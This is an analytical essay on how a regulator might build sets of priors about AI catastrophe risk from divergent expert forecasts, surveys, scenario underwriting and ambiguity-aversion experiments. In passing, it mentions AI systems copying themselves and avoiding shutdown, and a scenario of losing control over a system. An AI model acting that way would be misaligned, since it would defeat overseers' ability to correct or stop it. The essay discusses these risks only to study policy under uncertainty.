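People may disagree even when they use the same definition and have weeks to talk. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all domain experts, while the sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls.

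The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

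The project found moderate evidence that neither lack of effort nor misunderstanding explained the gap. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both sides also thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics.

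The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being: the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Because both the horizon and the definition changed, we can't tell how much each narrowed the gap, but the groups clearly disagreed about timing. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

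The sceptics and the concerned group could not agree on the danger from AI in this century. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Both groups appealed to history, but the historical record does not establish which precedent fits AI. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

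Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that one of the top questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides' estimates, or roughly one percentage point. In 2023, neither side expected their estimates to converge in the next few years.

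The 20% and 0.12% come from groups the institute chose because they disagreed, so they don't show what experts and forecasters in general believed. The concerned participants had been referred by members of the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The results are better evidence that well-informed people can still disagree after long discussion. An analyst therefore can't assume that one side would give up its number if it understood the other side.

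### Who answers

People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on AI safety, attend a summit about it and answer surveys on it. The summit attendees' median is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think. The 2023 tournament has a similar problem, since 42% of its domain experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

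The 2023 survey of researchers tried to avoid this bias. Its organisers invited about 20,000 people, paid those who took part and did not mention risk in the invitation. About 15% responded. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that enthusiasts did not produce the median of 5%, because researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median. That agreement is good evidence against one kind of bias, but it also weakens the figure, because 5% may be what many people say when they think something is unlikely but possible.

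Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers and concludes that they are mostly not worried. Grace notes that the survey's response rate was only 4%. The survey result is also compatible with a 5% estimate of the probability of extinction, because someone can hold that estimate and worry more about other problems.

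### How the question is asked

The wording of a question can change the answer a great deal. In the tournament report, the public's median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question was phrased differently. Wording affected AI researchers' estimates of this risk less, and four versions of the extinction question in 2023 had medians of 5% or 10%. But their forecasts of AI progress were very sensitive to wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date for the same chance of machines doing every occupation was 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the difference.

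Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the 2023 survey, objected to asking about extinction at all. The objection applies most strongly to respondents with no settled view, who may take the question as a sign that the danger is substantial. Leaving extinction out would not be neutral either, because respondents could not then say whether they consider it likely or negligible.

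The LEAP organisers had to revise their first report and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* in 2025, after presenting predictions of what panellists would answer as if they were probabilities of the events themselves. Someone can expect 30% of experts to choose an outcome without thinking that the outcome has a 30% chance of happening.

### Whether the figures are evidence

Shendruk objects that no data support p(doom), the industry's term for the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A figure such as 10% sounds scientific, which she thinks lends authority to a wild claim. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly suggests that within an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If researchers mean that, an analyst who treats 10% as a measured frequency has misunderstood them.

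The lack of a track record makes this criticism hard to answer. Superforecasters have stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* could compare predictions with results after one year. Nobody has a comparable record for events 75 years away, or for a catastrophe that has never happened. Most of the short-range questions from the adversarial collaboration will have answers in 2030, but the institute leaves open how much to trust the more accurate side about 2100.

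Grace concedes that such forecasts are probably unreliable but defends them for two other reasons. They disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Policymakers also have to guess how much good and harm a technology will do when they decide whether to hurry or regulate it, and she would rather they use the stated guesses of many informed people than their own unstated ones.

This is a good reason to collect the figures, but a weak reason to rely on any exact value. It applies equally to low estimates, since no count of past cases supports 0.12% any more than 20%. A critic who rejects the high estimates for lack of data therefore can't assume that the true probability is close to zero.

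For someone using several priors, the missing data are a reason to consider more than one probability, but they do not show what the highest and lowest should be. The maxmin regulator's decision depends on the upper end of the range, where these surveys are weakest because a few respondents with unusual views determine it. Methods for combining the estimates have to address those respondents' influence.

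## Turning divergent estimates into a set of priors

Under the maxmin rule, the choice between release, testing and prohibition depends only on the highest probability of danger in the set. Median estimates in the surveys of AI catastrophe include 2%, 6% and 25%, and an analyst might be tempted to use any of them as the upper bound in the licensing example.

| Upper bound | Release | Test first | Prohibit | Maxmin choice |
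|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −10.2 | **3.88** | 0 | Test first |
| 6% | −50.6 | −0.36 | **0** | Prohibit |
| 25% | −242.5 | −20.5 | **0** | Prohibit |

However, the three figures don't all estimate the probability of the same event. The 2% and 6% are for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, while the 25% is for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100. None of them concerns a single system that a regulator might license. The figures show how sensitive the decision is, but an analyst should not combine them into a range from 2% to 25%.

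### Hulls, trimming and contamination

Suppose instead that ten experts estimate the probability that the system in the licensing example is dangerous, and their estimates are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 12%.

The most inclusive method is to take the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the experts' priors:

C = {λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ : every λᵢ ≥ 0, and the λᵢ add up to 1}

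With only two states, this is the range from the lowest estimate to the highest, 0.1% to 12%. At 12%, testing has an expected utility of −6.72, so the regulator prohibits the system. Yet nine of the ten experts gave estimates at which testing is better than prohibition.

A trimmed hull leaves out the most extreme estimates. If x₁ to xₙ are the estimates in ascending order, dropping k at each end gives

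C = [xₖ₊₁, xₙ₋ₖ]

Dropping the lowest and highest estimates leaves 0.2% to 2%, and the regulator tests. Trimming helps less when many people give high figures. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle 90% of answers to the extinction question ran from 0% to 70%, so a regulator who dropped the top and bottom 5% would still have an upper bound of 70%. With more than two states, the analyst also has to decide what counts as extreme, because an expert can hold an unusual view of one event and an ordinary view of another.

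A third method, epsilon-contamination, puts a band around a pooled estimate p₀:

C = {(1 − ε)p₀ + εq : q is any prior}

ε measures how much the user doubts the estimate. The ten experts' average is 1.76%, so an ε of 5% gives a range from 1.67% to 6.67%, and the regulator prohibits the system. Any ε above about 4% leads to prohibition, because q can assign the danger a probability of 1. Using this set amounts to weighting each option's worst outcome by ε and its expected utility at p₀ by 1 − ε, which is a compromise between maximin and expected utility.

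A milder version restricts q to the experts' hull. Ellsberg's rule has this form, as does Gajdos and colleagues' model, which shrinks a set towards its centre. With this restriction, the upper end is 1.76% + ε × 10.24%, and the regulator prohibits only if ε exceeds about 38%. Contamination is easy to explain, but in the unrestricted version 5 of the 6.67 percentage points in the upper bound come from ε itself.

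### Sets of weights on experts

Suppose nine experts put the probability of an event at 0.4 and one puts it at 0.1. The hull runs from 0.1 to 0.4, and it would be the same if nine had said 0.1 and one 0.4. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, use this example to show that the hull ignores how many experts hold each view. In their method, the decision maker chooses a set Λ of acceptable ways to divide the weight among the experts:

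C = {λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ : λ is in Λ}

The result is a single pooled prior if Λ contains one division of the weight among the experts, and the hull if it contains every division. If a regulator decides that no expert should have more than 20% of the weight, the highest average is 3.3%, reached by putting 20% on each of the five highest estimates, and the lowest is 0.22%. The regulator therefore tests. With these ten experts, it would prohibit only if it were willing to give one person more than about 39% of the weight.

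The method also works when experts report ranges. Suppose expert A says 0.1% to 1%, expert B says 2% to 10%, and the regulator would give B between 30% and 60% of the weight. The combined range is 0.67% to 6.4%, and at 6.4% testing is worth −0.78. The regulator can get the same answer without seeing the ranges. A's lowest valuation of testing is 4.94 and B's is −4.6, and giving B 60% of the weight yields −0.78. Crès and colleagues prove that the two calculations always give the same result, so experts who can value an option don't have to state all their beliefs.

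Their argument for the method rests on an axiom about groups of options. If every expert thinks an option is worth at least a certain weighted average of the values of some other options, the decision maker must think so too. Assuming that everyone follows the maxmin rule and shares a utility function, this axiom holds exactly when the decision maker uses some closed, convex Λ. Respecting unanimous preferences between pairs of options is not enough. If one expert thinks a state's probability is at least one half and another thinks it is at most one half, a decision maker could settle on exactly one half without contradicting any preference the two share. Crès and colleagues find such confidence poorly justified, because each expert is uncertain, and their axiom forbids it.

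The theorem does not determine whether the cap should be 20% or 40%. As Crès and colleagues note, Λ can reflect both what the decision maker knows about the experts and how much the decision maker dislikes uncertainty. Belief and attitude are therefore as hard to separate in Λ as in the original set of priors.

The regulator also cannot find the right set by studying their own choices. Siniscalchi calls a prior plausible if, for some group of options, the person chooses as though maximising expected utility under that prior and no other. A maxmin regulator who puts the probability of danger between 0.1% and 5% has two plausible priors. They use 5% for options that do worse when the system is dangerous, and 0.1% for options that do better, such as inspections. This definition has the advantage of giving the same priors whether an observer describes the choices with maxmin or alpha-maxmin.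 But it identifies only priors that already guide someone's choices, so a regulator who is still building the set cannot use it to decide which priors to include.

### Pooling everything into one prior

Many analysts would average the ten estimates and maximise expected utility. The average is 1.76%, which leads to testing. Leaving out the highest estimate lowers the average to 0.62% but doesn't change the decision. A theorem also supports averaging. If each expert has a single prior, then under some technical conditions the decision maker's prior is a weighted average of theirs exactly when the decision maker accepts every comparison of expected utilities on which they all agree. Each expert's weight can naturally be interpreted as the probability that this expert is the one who is right.

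Defenders can also answer the complaint that one number hides how little anyone knows. Lassiter (2019), in *Representing credal imprecision*, suggests replacing sets of priors with hierarchical Bayesian models, which assign probabilities to the probabilities. Such a model can distinguish ten experts who all estimate 1.76% from ten whose differing estimates average 1.76%, and it does not require a sharp line between admissible and inadmissible priors.

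However, there are several ways to average. The geometric average, which multiplies the experts' probabilities instead of adding them, gives 0.59%. The median is 0.4%, and at that probability the regulator should release the system. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, shows that arithmetic and geometric pooling follow from different assumptions about how confidence falls with distance from an expert's figures, and few regulators could say which assumption is right.

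Averaging can also preserve a spurious agreement. In Hill's example, two central bankers are considering a rise in interest rates. Laura, a labour specialist, puts the chance of a limited effect at 90% for the labour market and 10% for real estate. Ray, a real estate specialist, gives the reverse. Each puts the chance that both effects will be limited at 9%, so every weighted average is also 9%. If the bank trusted each of them only on their own subject, it would put the chance of a limited effect at 90% for each sector and at least 80% for both together.

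The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a capable system and a failure of society's defences, and that the two are independent. An AI researcher puts the first at 50% and the second at 2%, and a security expert gives the reverse. Both therefore put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, and the regulator tests. If the regulator instead trusts each expert on their own subject, the probability is 25%, and the regulator prohibits. Using a hull or a set of weights would not have helped, because every average of the two priors still gives 1%.

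Hill solves this by giving each expert a separate weight on each subject and choosing the prior with the smallest weighted distance from all their figures. If Laura and Ray each had nine times the other's weight on their own subject, and their shared 9% had almost no weight, using squared distances would give 82% for each sector. This method requires the regulator to find many more weights, and the experts to report the parts of their estimates as well as the total.

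A pooled prior is the better choice when experts have track records that justify the weights. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophe, but the average is still worth calculating. If the upper bound is many times higher than any reasonable average, the analyst should be able to explain why.

### Matching the set to the stakes

A regional governor asks meteorologists how likely fumes from a proposed factory are to reach nearby maize farms. Their estimates differ, but the governor takes one in 100,000 as a representative upper figure and approves the factory. The project falls through, and another company wants to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. Its pollen is just as likely to reach the farms, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger. The governor now hesitates to rely on the estimate.

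Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, argues that this is reasonable, because more important decisions require more confidence in the beliefs behind them. The plain maxmin rule can't produce the governor's choices, since multiplying every utility by a thousand doesn't change how it ranks the options. Hill therefore replaces the single set with a series of nested sets. A wider set represents greater confidence, because a statement has to be true of more priors to hold across the whole set. The decision maker assigns a set to each level of stakes and applies the maxmin rule to that set. For instance, an engineer might have a 95% confidence interval of 0.02% to 0.05% for the probability that a reactor part fails, and a 99% interval of 0.005% to 0.065%. The engineer might use the narrower interval for a minor decision and the wider one for a major decision.

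In the version that Hill studies most closely, an option's stakes are its worst possible outcome. Suppose the licensing regulator uses the trimmed range of 0.2% to 2% for options that can't end worse than −100, and the full range of 0.1% to 12% for the rest. Testing is then worth 3.88 and release −111.2, so the regulator tests. If the full range had applied to both, the regulator would have prohibited the system. If every utility were ten times larger, testing would also need the full range, so its value would be −67.2 and the regulator would prohibit the system.

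Hill suggests the rule for areas where people debate the precautionary principle, and *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2019) defends it as a rational way to handle severe uncertainty in policy. The rule explains why a regulator could rely on a rough estimate for a minor product and not for a powerful AI system. But the stakes of an AI catastrophe call for the widest set of priors, which includes the most doubtful estimates, so the regulator still has to decide which estimates to leave out.

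### Keeping what the data cannot rule out

Economists who use the multiplier rule often let data set the limit. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, surround a standard model with alternatives that would be hard to tell apart from it in a record of realistic length. Imagine a statistician who thinks models A and B equally likely, looks at the data and picks whichever fits better. The detection-error probability is the average chance of a mistake:

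½ × (chance of picking B when A is true) + ½ × (chance of picking A when B is true)

An error probability of 50% means the data cannot help tell the models apart, and one near 0% means the alternative is easy to reject. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* gives a formula for models that differ only in the mean of a normally distributed shock. If the means differ by w standard deviations and there are T observations, the error probability is Φ(−|w|√T/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 200 quarters of data, Anderson and colleagues calculate an error probability of 24% for a w of 0.1, 8% for 0.2 and 0.2% for 0.4. An economist who kept every alternative with an error probability of at least 10% would include values of w up to about 0.18.

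This method replaces the λ of the multiplier rule with a number that people can discuss. The user still has to choose the acceptable error rate, but the main difficulty for AI is the lack of data. Suppose the standard estimate of danger is 0.3% and the set also includes every higher probability whose error probability is at least 10%. With one release on record, the set would extend to about 80%. With 20 independent releases of comparable systems, it would extend to about 9%. Getting the upper bound below 5.66%, where the regulator stops prohibiting, would take about 45 releases. The method is more promising for parts of the problem that produce frequent data, such as how often a monitoring system misses a planted fault.

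### Outliers, exaggeration and sharp boundaries

With the full hull, the expert who said 12% alone determines the policy. Trimming the estimates or capping their weights prevents this, but could also remove the only person who has noticed a new danger. It is better to ask for the argument behind the figure before dropping it. That takes time and may not produce agreement, as the 2023 adversarial collaboration showed.

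Experts who know how the regulator will use their answers also have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes 3% but wants a prohibition only has to say 6%. A sceptic cannot do the same in reverse, because lowering an estimate from 0.3% to zero does not affect the upper bound. If the highest of the ten estimates rose from 12% to 100%, the average would rise to 10.56% and the upper bound with a 20% cap on weights to 20.9%, and both would lead to prohibition. The trimmed range would still end at 2%. Trimming is the best protection against one person who exaggerates, but two people acting together could defeat it. Trimming more answers means discarding more honest ones. Rewarding experts for accuracy works only for questions that will be settled within a few years.

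The boundary of the set causes a different problem. An upper bound of 5.6% leads to testing and one of 5.7% leads to prohibition, but nobody can tell these probabilities apart. The mistake is small by the rule's own standard, since testing is worth about −0.04 at 5.7%. It looks much larger to someone who believes the best guess of 0.3%, under which prohibition gives up 5.68. A variational penalty would soften the boundary, but it is hard to specify. A simpler remedy is to report the threshold and ask whether a probability above 5.66% deserves to be taken seriously. This avoids false precision, but it leaves the regulator without an answer when serious estimates fall on both sides.

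### Scenarios instead of opinions

Where tested models exist, as in climate science, an analyst can use their predictions as priors instead of collecting opinions about the final outcome. No such models exist for AI catastrophe, but scenarios can partly replace them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that analysts can't assign a probability to a disaster nobody has imagined, and that people tend to assume nothing worse will happen than has happened before. It proposes that an agency write a detailed story of a catastrophe and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The agency then adds the results to its overall estimate of the risk, publishes them and repeats the process with another story.

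The AI scenarios follow the model of a US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. In one AI scenario, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, and 5,000 people ride in them before the subway shuts down. Underwriters can use these details to ask specific questions, such as whether the terrorist could get into a laboratory, which are easier to answer than how likely an AI catastrophe is in general.

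Carpenter and colleagues also model an analyst who skips the exercise and notices only a fraction π of the risk from imagined disasters. This analyst underestimates the expected loss from those disasters by a fraction 1 − π. However, Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is no real catastrophe to check the underwriters' figures against, and that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about the dangers still missing. Writers and underwriters may also be too anxious and produce inflated estimates.

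The proposal leads to one running estimate, but an analyst could build a set by keeping several underwriting teams apart. Suppose two teams assess three scenarios that can't happen together:

| Scenario | Team A | Team B | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 0.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Failure of power grids | 2% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Loss of control over the system | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
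| Total | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.2% |

Both teams give a total of 2.5%, but they agree no more than Laura and Ray did. Taking the higher figure for each scenario gives 4.2%. Neither team believes that total, but the regulator can't easily rule it out. At 4.2%, testing is still the best option. Adding 1.5 percentage points for scenarios nobody has thought of would raise the total to 5.7% and lead to prohibition, but no underwriter can say whether 1.5 points is the right amount.

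Scenarios therefore show where judgement enters, though they still require it. If the upper bound depends on a biological attack, the regulator can ask biologists about it, or license the system on condition that it refuses to help with such work. The regulator can do neither with only a survey answer of 6%. The main danger of scenarios is that vivid detail makes a story feel more likely, even though each added detail can only lower its probability.

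### A procedure for building the set

A regulator could combine these methods as follows:

1. Define the event, the deadline and the severity, and ask for a probability under each option for this particular system. Leave out survey figures that answer a different question.
2. Calculate the probabilities at which the decision changes. In the licensing example they are 0.44% and 5.66%.
3. Choose the experts, and settle the rules for trimming and weighting, before seeing any answers.
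4. Ask each expert for a range, for the steps that lead to the catastrophe and for the reasons behind each figure.
5. Compare the full hull, the trimmed hull and a set with capped weights. If all three lead to the same choice, their differences don't matter.
6. If they lead to different choices, find the scenarios behind the estimates that cross a threshold, and give them to a separate team to assess. Keep the estimates whose reasoning survives.
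7. Add an explicit allowance for dangers that nobody has described, and publish it with the upper bound and the thresholds.

A set is probably too wide if its upper end depends on one person who can't describe how the catastrophe would happen, or if most of its width comes from the allowance for unknown dangers. Another sign is that the same method would have prohibited many products that the regulator has approved and still considers reasonable risks. Regulators should also worry if the set is so wide that no test result could change the decision.

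A set of priors is probably too narrow if it leaves out the estimates of informed people whose arguments nobody has answered, or if all the experts have similar training and employers. It may also be too narrow if the experts agree on the overall probability but disagree about the steps behind it. If a panel's ranges often missed the truth on questions that already have answers, its range for a catastrophe is likely to be too narrow as well.

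## Estimating how averse to ambiguity people are

A regulator who has settled on a set of priors still needs a number for their attitude to ambiguity, such as α or θ, unless they use the plain maxmin rule. Economists estimate these numbers from people's choices. Most of the choices are between small bets on draws from urns, but some studies ask about disputed health and environmental risks.

### The ambiguity premium

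Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (2018), in *The strength of sensitivity to ambiguity*, measure how strongly a person dislikes ambiguity by an ambiguity premium. For any bet, the premium is

X − Y

where Y is the sure amount that the person finds as good as the bet. X is the sure amount that someone neutral to ambiguity, with the same beliefs and the same attitude to risk, would find as good. Because both people share beliefs and risk aversion, neither pessimism about the odds nor a dislike of risk counts towards the premium.

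Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and the urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. You think the two colours are equally likely and you are neutral to risk, so the ticket would be worth $50 to you if you were also neutral to ambiguity. If the least you would accept for it is $43, your ambiguity premium is $7, or 14% of the ticket's expected value.

To convert the premium into an alpha, an analyst has to know which chances of winning you consider possible. If they run from 1/2 − d to 1/2 + d, the alpha-maxmin rule values the ticket at 100 × (1/2 + d − 2dα). Setting this equal to 43 gives

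α = 1/2 + 0.035/d

The smooth model also needs second-order weights. With the exponential φ used earlier and equal weights on the two ends of the range, θ is the solution of

½ exp(−θL) + ½ exp(−θH) = exp(−43θ)

where L and H are the ticket's expected payoffs at the low and high ends.

| Chances considered possible | α | Weight on worst case, Ellsberg's rule | θ, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0.57 | 14% | 0.006 |
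| 30% to 70% | 0.68 | 35% | 0.038 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.85 | 70% | 0.23 |

So the same $7 can come from someone who is nearly neutral to ambiguity or from someone who nearly follows plain maxmin. If the range were 43% to 57%, alpha would be exactly 1.

The conversion also works for an insurer's prices. Suppose an insurer would charge $3,000 to cover a $100,000 loss with a known chance of 2.55%, but $3,300 if the chance were 0.1% under one model and 5% under another. The extra $300 is a loading for ambiguity, and it implies an alpha of about 0.56. Calculating alpha requires both prices, because any insurance price also covers running costs and the capital the insurer must hold.

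### Bets on even chances

The main survey of the laboratory evidence is Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen's chapter *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015). According to Cubitt and colleagues, the average ambiguity premium in the studies it covers is about 14% of expected value, compared with about 17% for risk. Most of these studies subtract the price people put on a bet on an urn with an unknown mix of colours from the price they put on the same bet with a known mix. This method counts anyone who suspects that the colour they bet on is the rarer one in the unknown urn as averse to ambiguity.

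Cubitt and colleagues tried to remove this error by estimating each person's beliefs. They showed students at Tilburg University two bags, one with seven orange balls and three blue and the other with the numbers reversed. A hidden draw decided which mix would fill a third bag. The students saw the balls that determined the draw only briefly, so they had only a rough idea of the odds. They then priced bets of €16 on each colour.

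Among the 84 students in the analysis, the mean and median premiums were both about 7%, half the average in the review. The standard deviation was about 17 percentage points, so many students would have paid much more than 7% to avoid ambiguity, and many others preferred ambiguity. Assuming that every student thought the two mixes equally likely, instead of estimating their beliefs, would have changed the premium by at least five percentage points for 31 of the 84.

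Distrust can produce the same error. Suppose a subject must bet on red and thinks there is a 10% chance that the experimenter has left out the red balls. Their probability of winning is 45% instead of 50%, so they would show a premium of 10% even if they were not averse to ambiguity. The simplest remedy is to let people choose the colour. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, let subjects choose the event they bet on and found that a large majority were neutral to ambiguity and only a few were averse.

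Another confound may have the opposite effect, making people look less averse to ambiguity than they are. Experimenters usually pay for one decision chosen at random, and a subject may treat this random choice as a hedge, much as Raiffa's coin toss hedges a bet on the urn.

### Unlikely events and losses

A regulator worried about catastrophe needs to know how people respond to unlikely losses, but the standard urn experiment offers an even chance of a gain. In *Ambiguity aversion is the exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) compared responses to both kinds of bet in an experiment with 501 people. Each person picked a colour before learning about the bets, then chose between a bag with a known mix of 100 chips and a bag with an unknown mix, which they could inspect afterwards. Two colours gave an even chance, and ten gave about a 10% chance. Each person faced only one kind of bet,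 so that their answers could not be influenced by another kind.

The experiment also measured the known chance that each person considered as good as the unknown one. This figure shows aversion to ambiguity if it is below the true average when the outcome is a gain, or above it when the outcome is a loss.

| Bet | Chose the unknown bag | Equivalent known chance, everyone | Equivalent known chance, excluding neutral people |
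|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 12% | 15% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 53% | 43% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 9% | 15% |

Between 63% and 78% of people were close to neutral, depending on the bet. The rest disliked ambiguity about likely gains and unlikely losses, and liked it about unlikely gains and likely losses. Kocher and colleagues had expected this fourfold pattern from earlier studies, but the evidence for it comes from small groups. Only about 25 of the people who faced the unlikely loss were not neutral. Of everyone who faced that loss, 63% preferred the unknown bag.

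No single alpha fits the last column. An epsilon-contamination set with ε = 0.3 reproduces all four figures, but only if alpha, the weight on the worst case, is 0.73 for gains and 0.27 for losses. These people treated a 10% chance as though it were more likely and a 50% chance as though it were less likely, whether they stood to win or lose, so they were not consistently pessimistic.

Baillon et al. (2012) describe this as insensitivity to likelihood, meaning that people distinguish too little between different probabilities and treat uncertain events too much like fifty-fifty chances. *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker, 2016) found the same tendency outside the student population. This matters for precaution because insensitivity can lead someone to pay heavily to avoid a rare disaster even if they don't dislike ambiguity. The same person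 would pay too little extra to avoid a disaster that was ten times more likely.

Among the bets in Kocher and colleagues' experiment, the one most like releasing an AI system gave a 90% chance of winning €10 and a 10% chance of losing €10. Of the 69 people who faced it, 58% chose the bag with unknown odds. Yet the median person considered that bag as bad as a known 12% chance of losing, which indicates aversion to ambiguity. These measures conflict, so the experiment does not settle whether people dislike ambiguity in this kind of bet.

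*Zooming in on Ambiguity Attitudes* (Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu, 2018) studied much rarer events with larger sums. A bag held tickets numbered between 1 and 200, but the 99 students did not know how many tickets there were or which numbers were on them. Each student picked six numbers, and bets on one to six of them had chances of roughly 0.5% to 3%. Some students could win €300, while the others received €300 at the start and could lose it.

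Most students gave a rare event more weight by itself than as part of a larger event. In the loss group, the chance assigned to one number plus the chance assigned to three others exceeded the chance assigned to all four together by a median of 0.75 percentage points, compared with 0.15 points in the gain group. About a third of the students were close to neutral throughout. There was little general dislike of ambiguity, and Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu note that an alpha very slightly above one half would fit the results.

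People who weigh rare events in this way might pay more for several narrow insurance contracts than for one contract covering the same losses. The same effect could distort the scenario method for building a set of priors. Respondents who value protection against a biological attack, a power failure and a loss of control separately may give a higher total than respondents who value protection against all three at once. An analyst who mistook the difference for ambiguity aversion would set alpha too high.

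### Climate policymakers and compound lotteries

Students may not be a good guide to people who make policy. Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, interviewed 80 people from 49 countries at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. They use "policymaker" broadly. Of the 80, 43 were negotiators, and most of the others came from campaign groups or universities. Each person could bet €50 on red or black from an urn with 50 balls of each colour, or from one of three others:

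- an urn in which a coin toss had decided whether every ball was red or every ball was black
- an urn for which one expert said that every ball was red and another said that every ball was black
- an urn with 100 balls in unknown proportion, as in Ellsberg's example

Of the policymakers, 57.5% preferred the known urn to Ellsberg's, 27.5% were indifferent and 15% preferred Ellsberg's. Among 189 students in Milan, who bet for €15, 70% preferred the known urn. Somewhat fewer people preferred the known urn to the one with conflicting experts (51% of policymakers and 62% of students). Disagreement between experts therefore did not put people off more than a lack of information did, although real experts are rarely as dogmatic as the two in this experiment.

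The coin-toss urn tests whether ambiguity aversion comes from failing to combine probabilities. The urn gives an even chance of either colour, so someone who combines its two stages correctly should value it as highly as the known urn. Earlier experiments by the economist Yoram Halevy found that people who fail to combine the stages also tend to be averse to ambiguity. If this mistake fully explained ambiguity aversion, a regulator would have no reason to copy the aversion.

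Difficulty with compound lotteries does not fully explain the aversion. Of the 46 policymakers who avoided Ellsberg's urn, 22 were indifferent between the coin-toss urn and the known one, as were 93 of the 133 students who avoided it. These people handled a two-stage lottery correctly and still disliked unknown odds. However, the coin-toss urn is about as simple as a compound lottery can be. Ellsberg's urn has 101 possible mixes, and someone who can average two mixes may still be unable to average 101.

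Berger and Bosetti recorded only which urn people preferred. The 57.5% is the share of policymakers who were averse to ambiguity and does not measure how averse they were. Someone who would give up one cent to avoid Ellsberg's urn counts the same as someone who would give up €20, so the figure cannot be converted into an alpha.

In this experiment, as in most others, participants could always choose the urn with known odds. People may dislike unknown odds mainly when they can see known odds beside them. A regulator deciding about an AI system has no version with known odds to compare it with, so aversion that depends on the comparison might not affect that decision.

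### Health and environmental hazards

In *Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) asked 646 adults at a shopping mall in North Carolina to consider a hypothetical move to one of two areas. Two studies gave different estimates of the risk of a pollution-related disease in Area A, while the risk in Area B was known. A computer changed the risk in Area B until each person found the areas equally good.

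When the studies gave 150 and 200 cases of nerve disease per million people, the average response was 178, slightly above the midpoint of 175. When the studies disagreed more, giving 110 and 240 cases, the average was 191, but the median was only 180. Much of the effect came from 13 of the 58 respondents to this version, who treated the risk as equal to the worse figure.

The order of the studies mattered at least as much as the ambiguity. When people read the figure of 240 first and 110 second, their average response fell to 170, below the midpoint. In other versions, people also learned which study was more recent, and this strengthened the effect. The average was then 197 if the worse study came last and 159 if it came first.

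Averaging the two orders removes most of this effect and gives an estimate of the ambiguity attitude alone:

| Studies (cases per million) | Worse study last | Worse study first | Average | Weight on worse study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 and 200 | 178 | 178 | 178 | 0.56 |
| 110 and 240 | 191 | 170 | 181 | 0.54 |
| 110 and 240, with dates | 197 | 159 | 178 | 0.53 |

If the two studies are the ends of the range, the last column is the alpha, which is only slightly above one half, as in the laboratory. When the studies disagree more, the response is further from the midpoint in absolute terms, but not in proportion to the gap between them. *Bayesian Decisions with Ambiguous Belief Aversion* (Viscusi and Magat, 1992) also found that aversion increases with the spread of the estimates at a decreasing rate.

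The source of a warning may matter less than how alarming it is. *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1999) reports that people tend to give disproportionate weight to the higher risk assessment regardless of who makes it, particularly when experts disagree. Smokers gave it less weight than non-smokers did.

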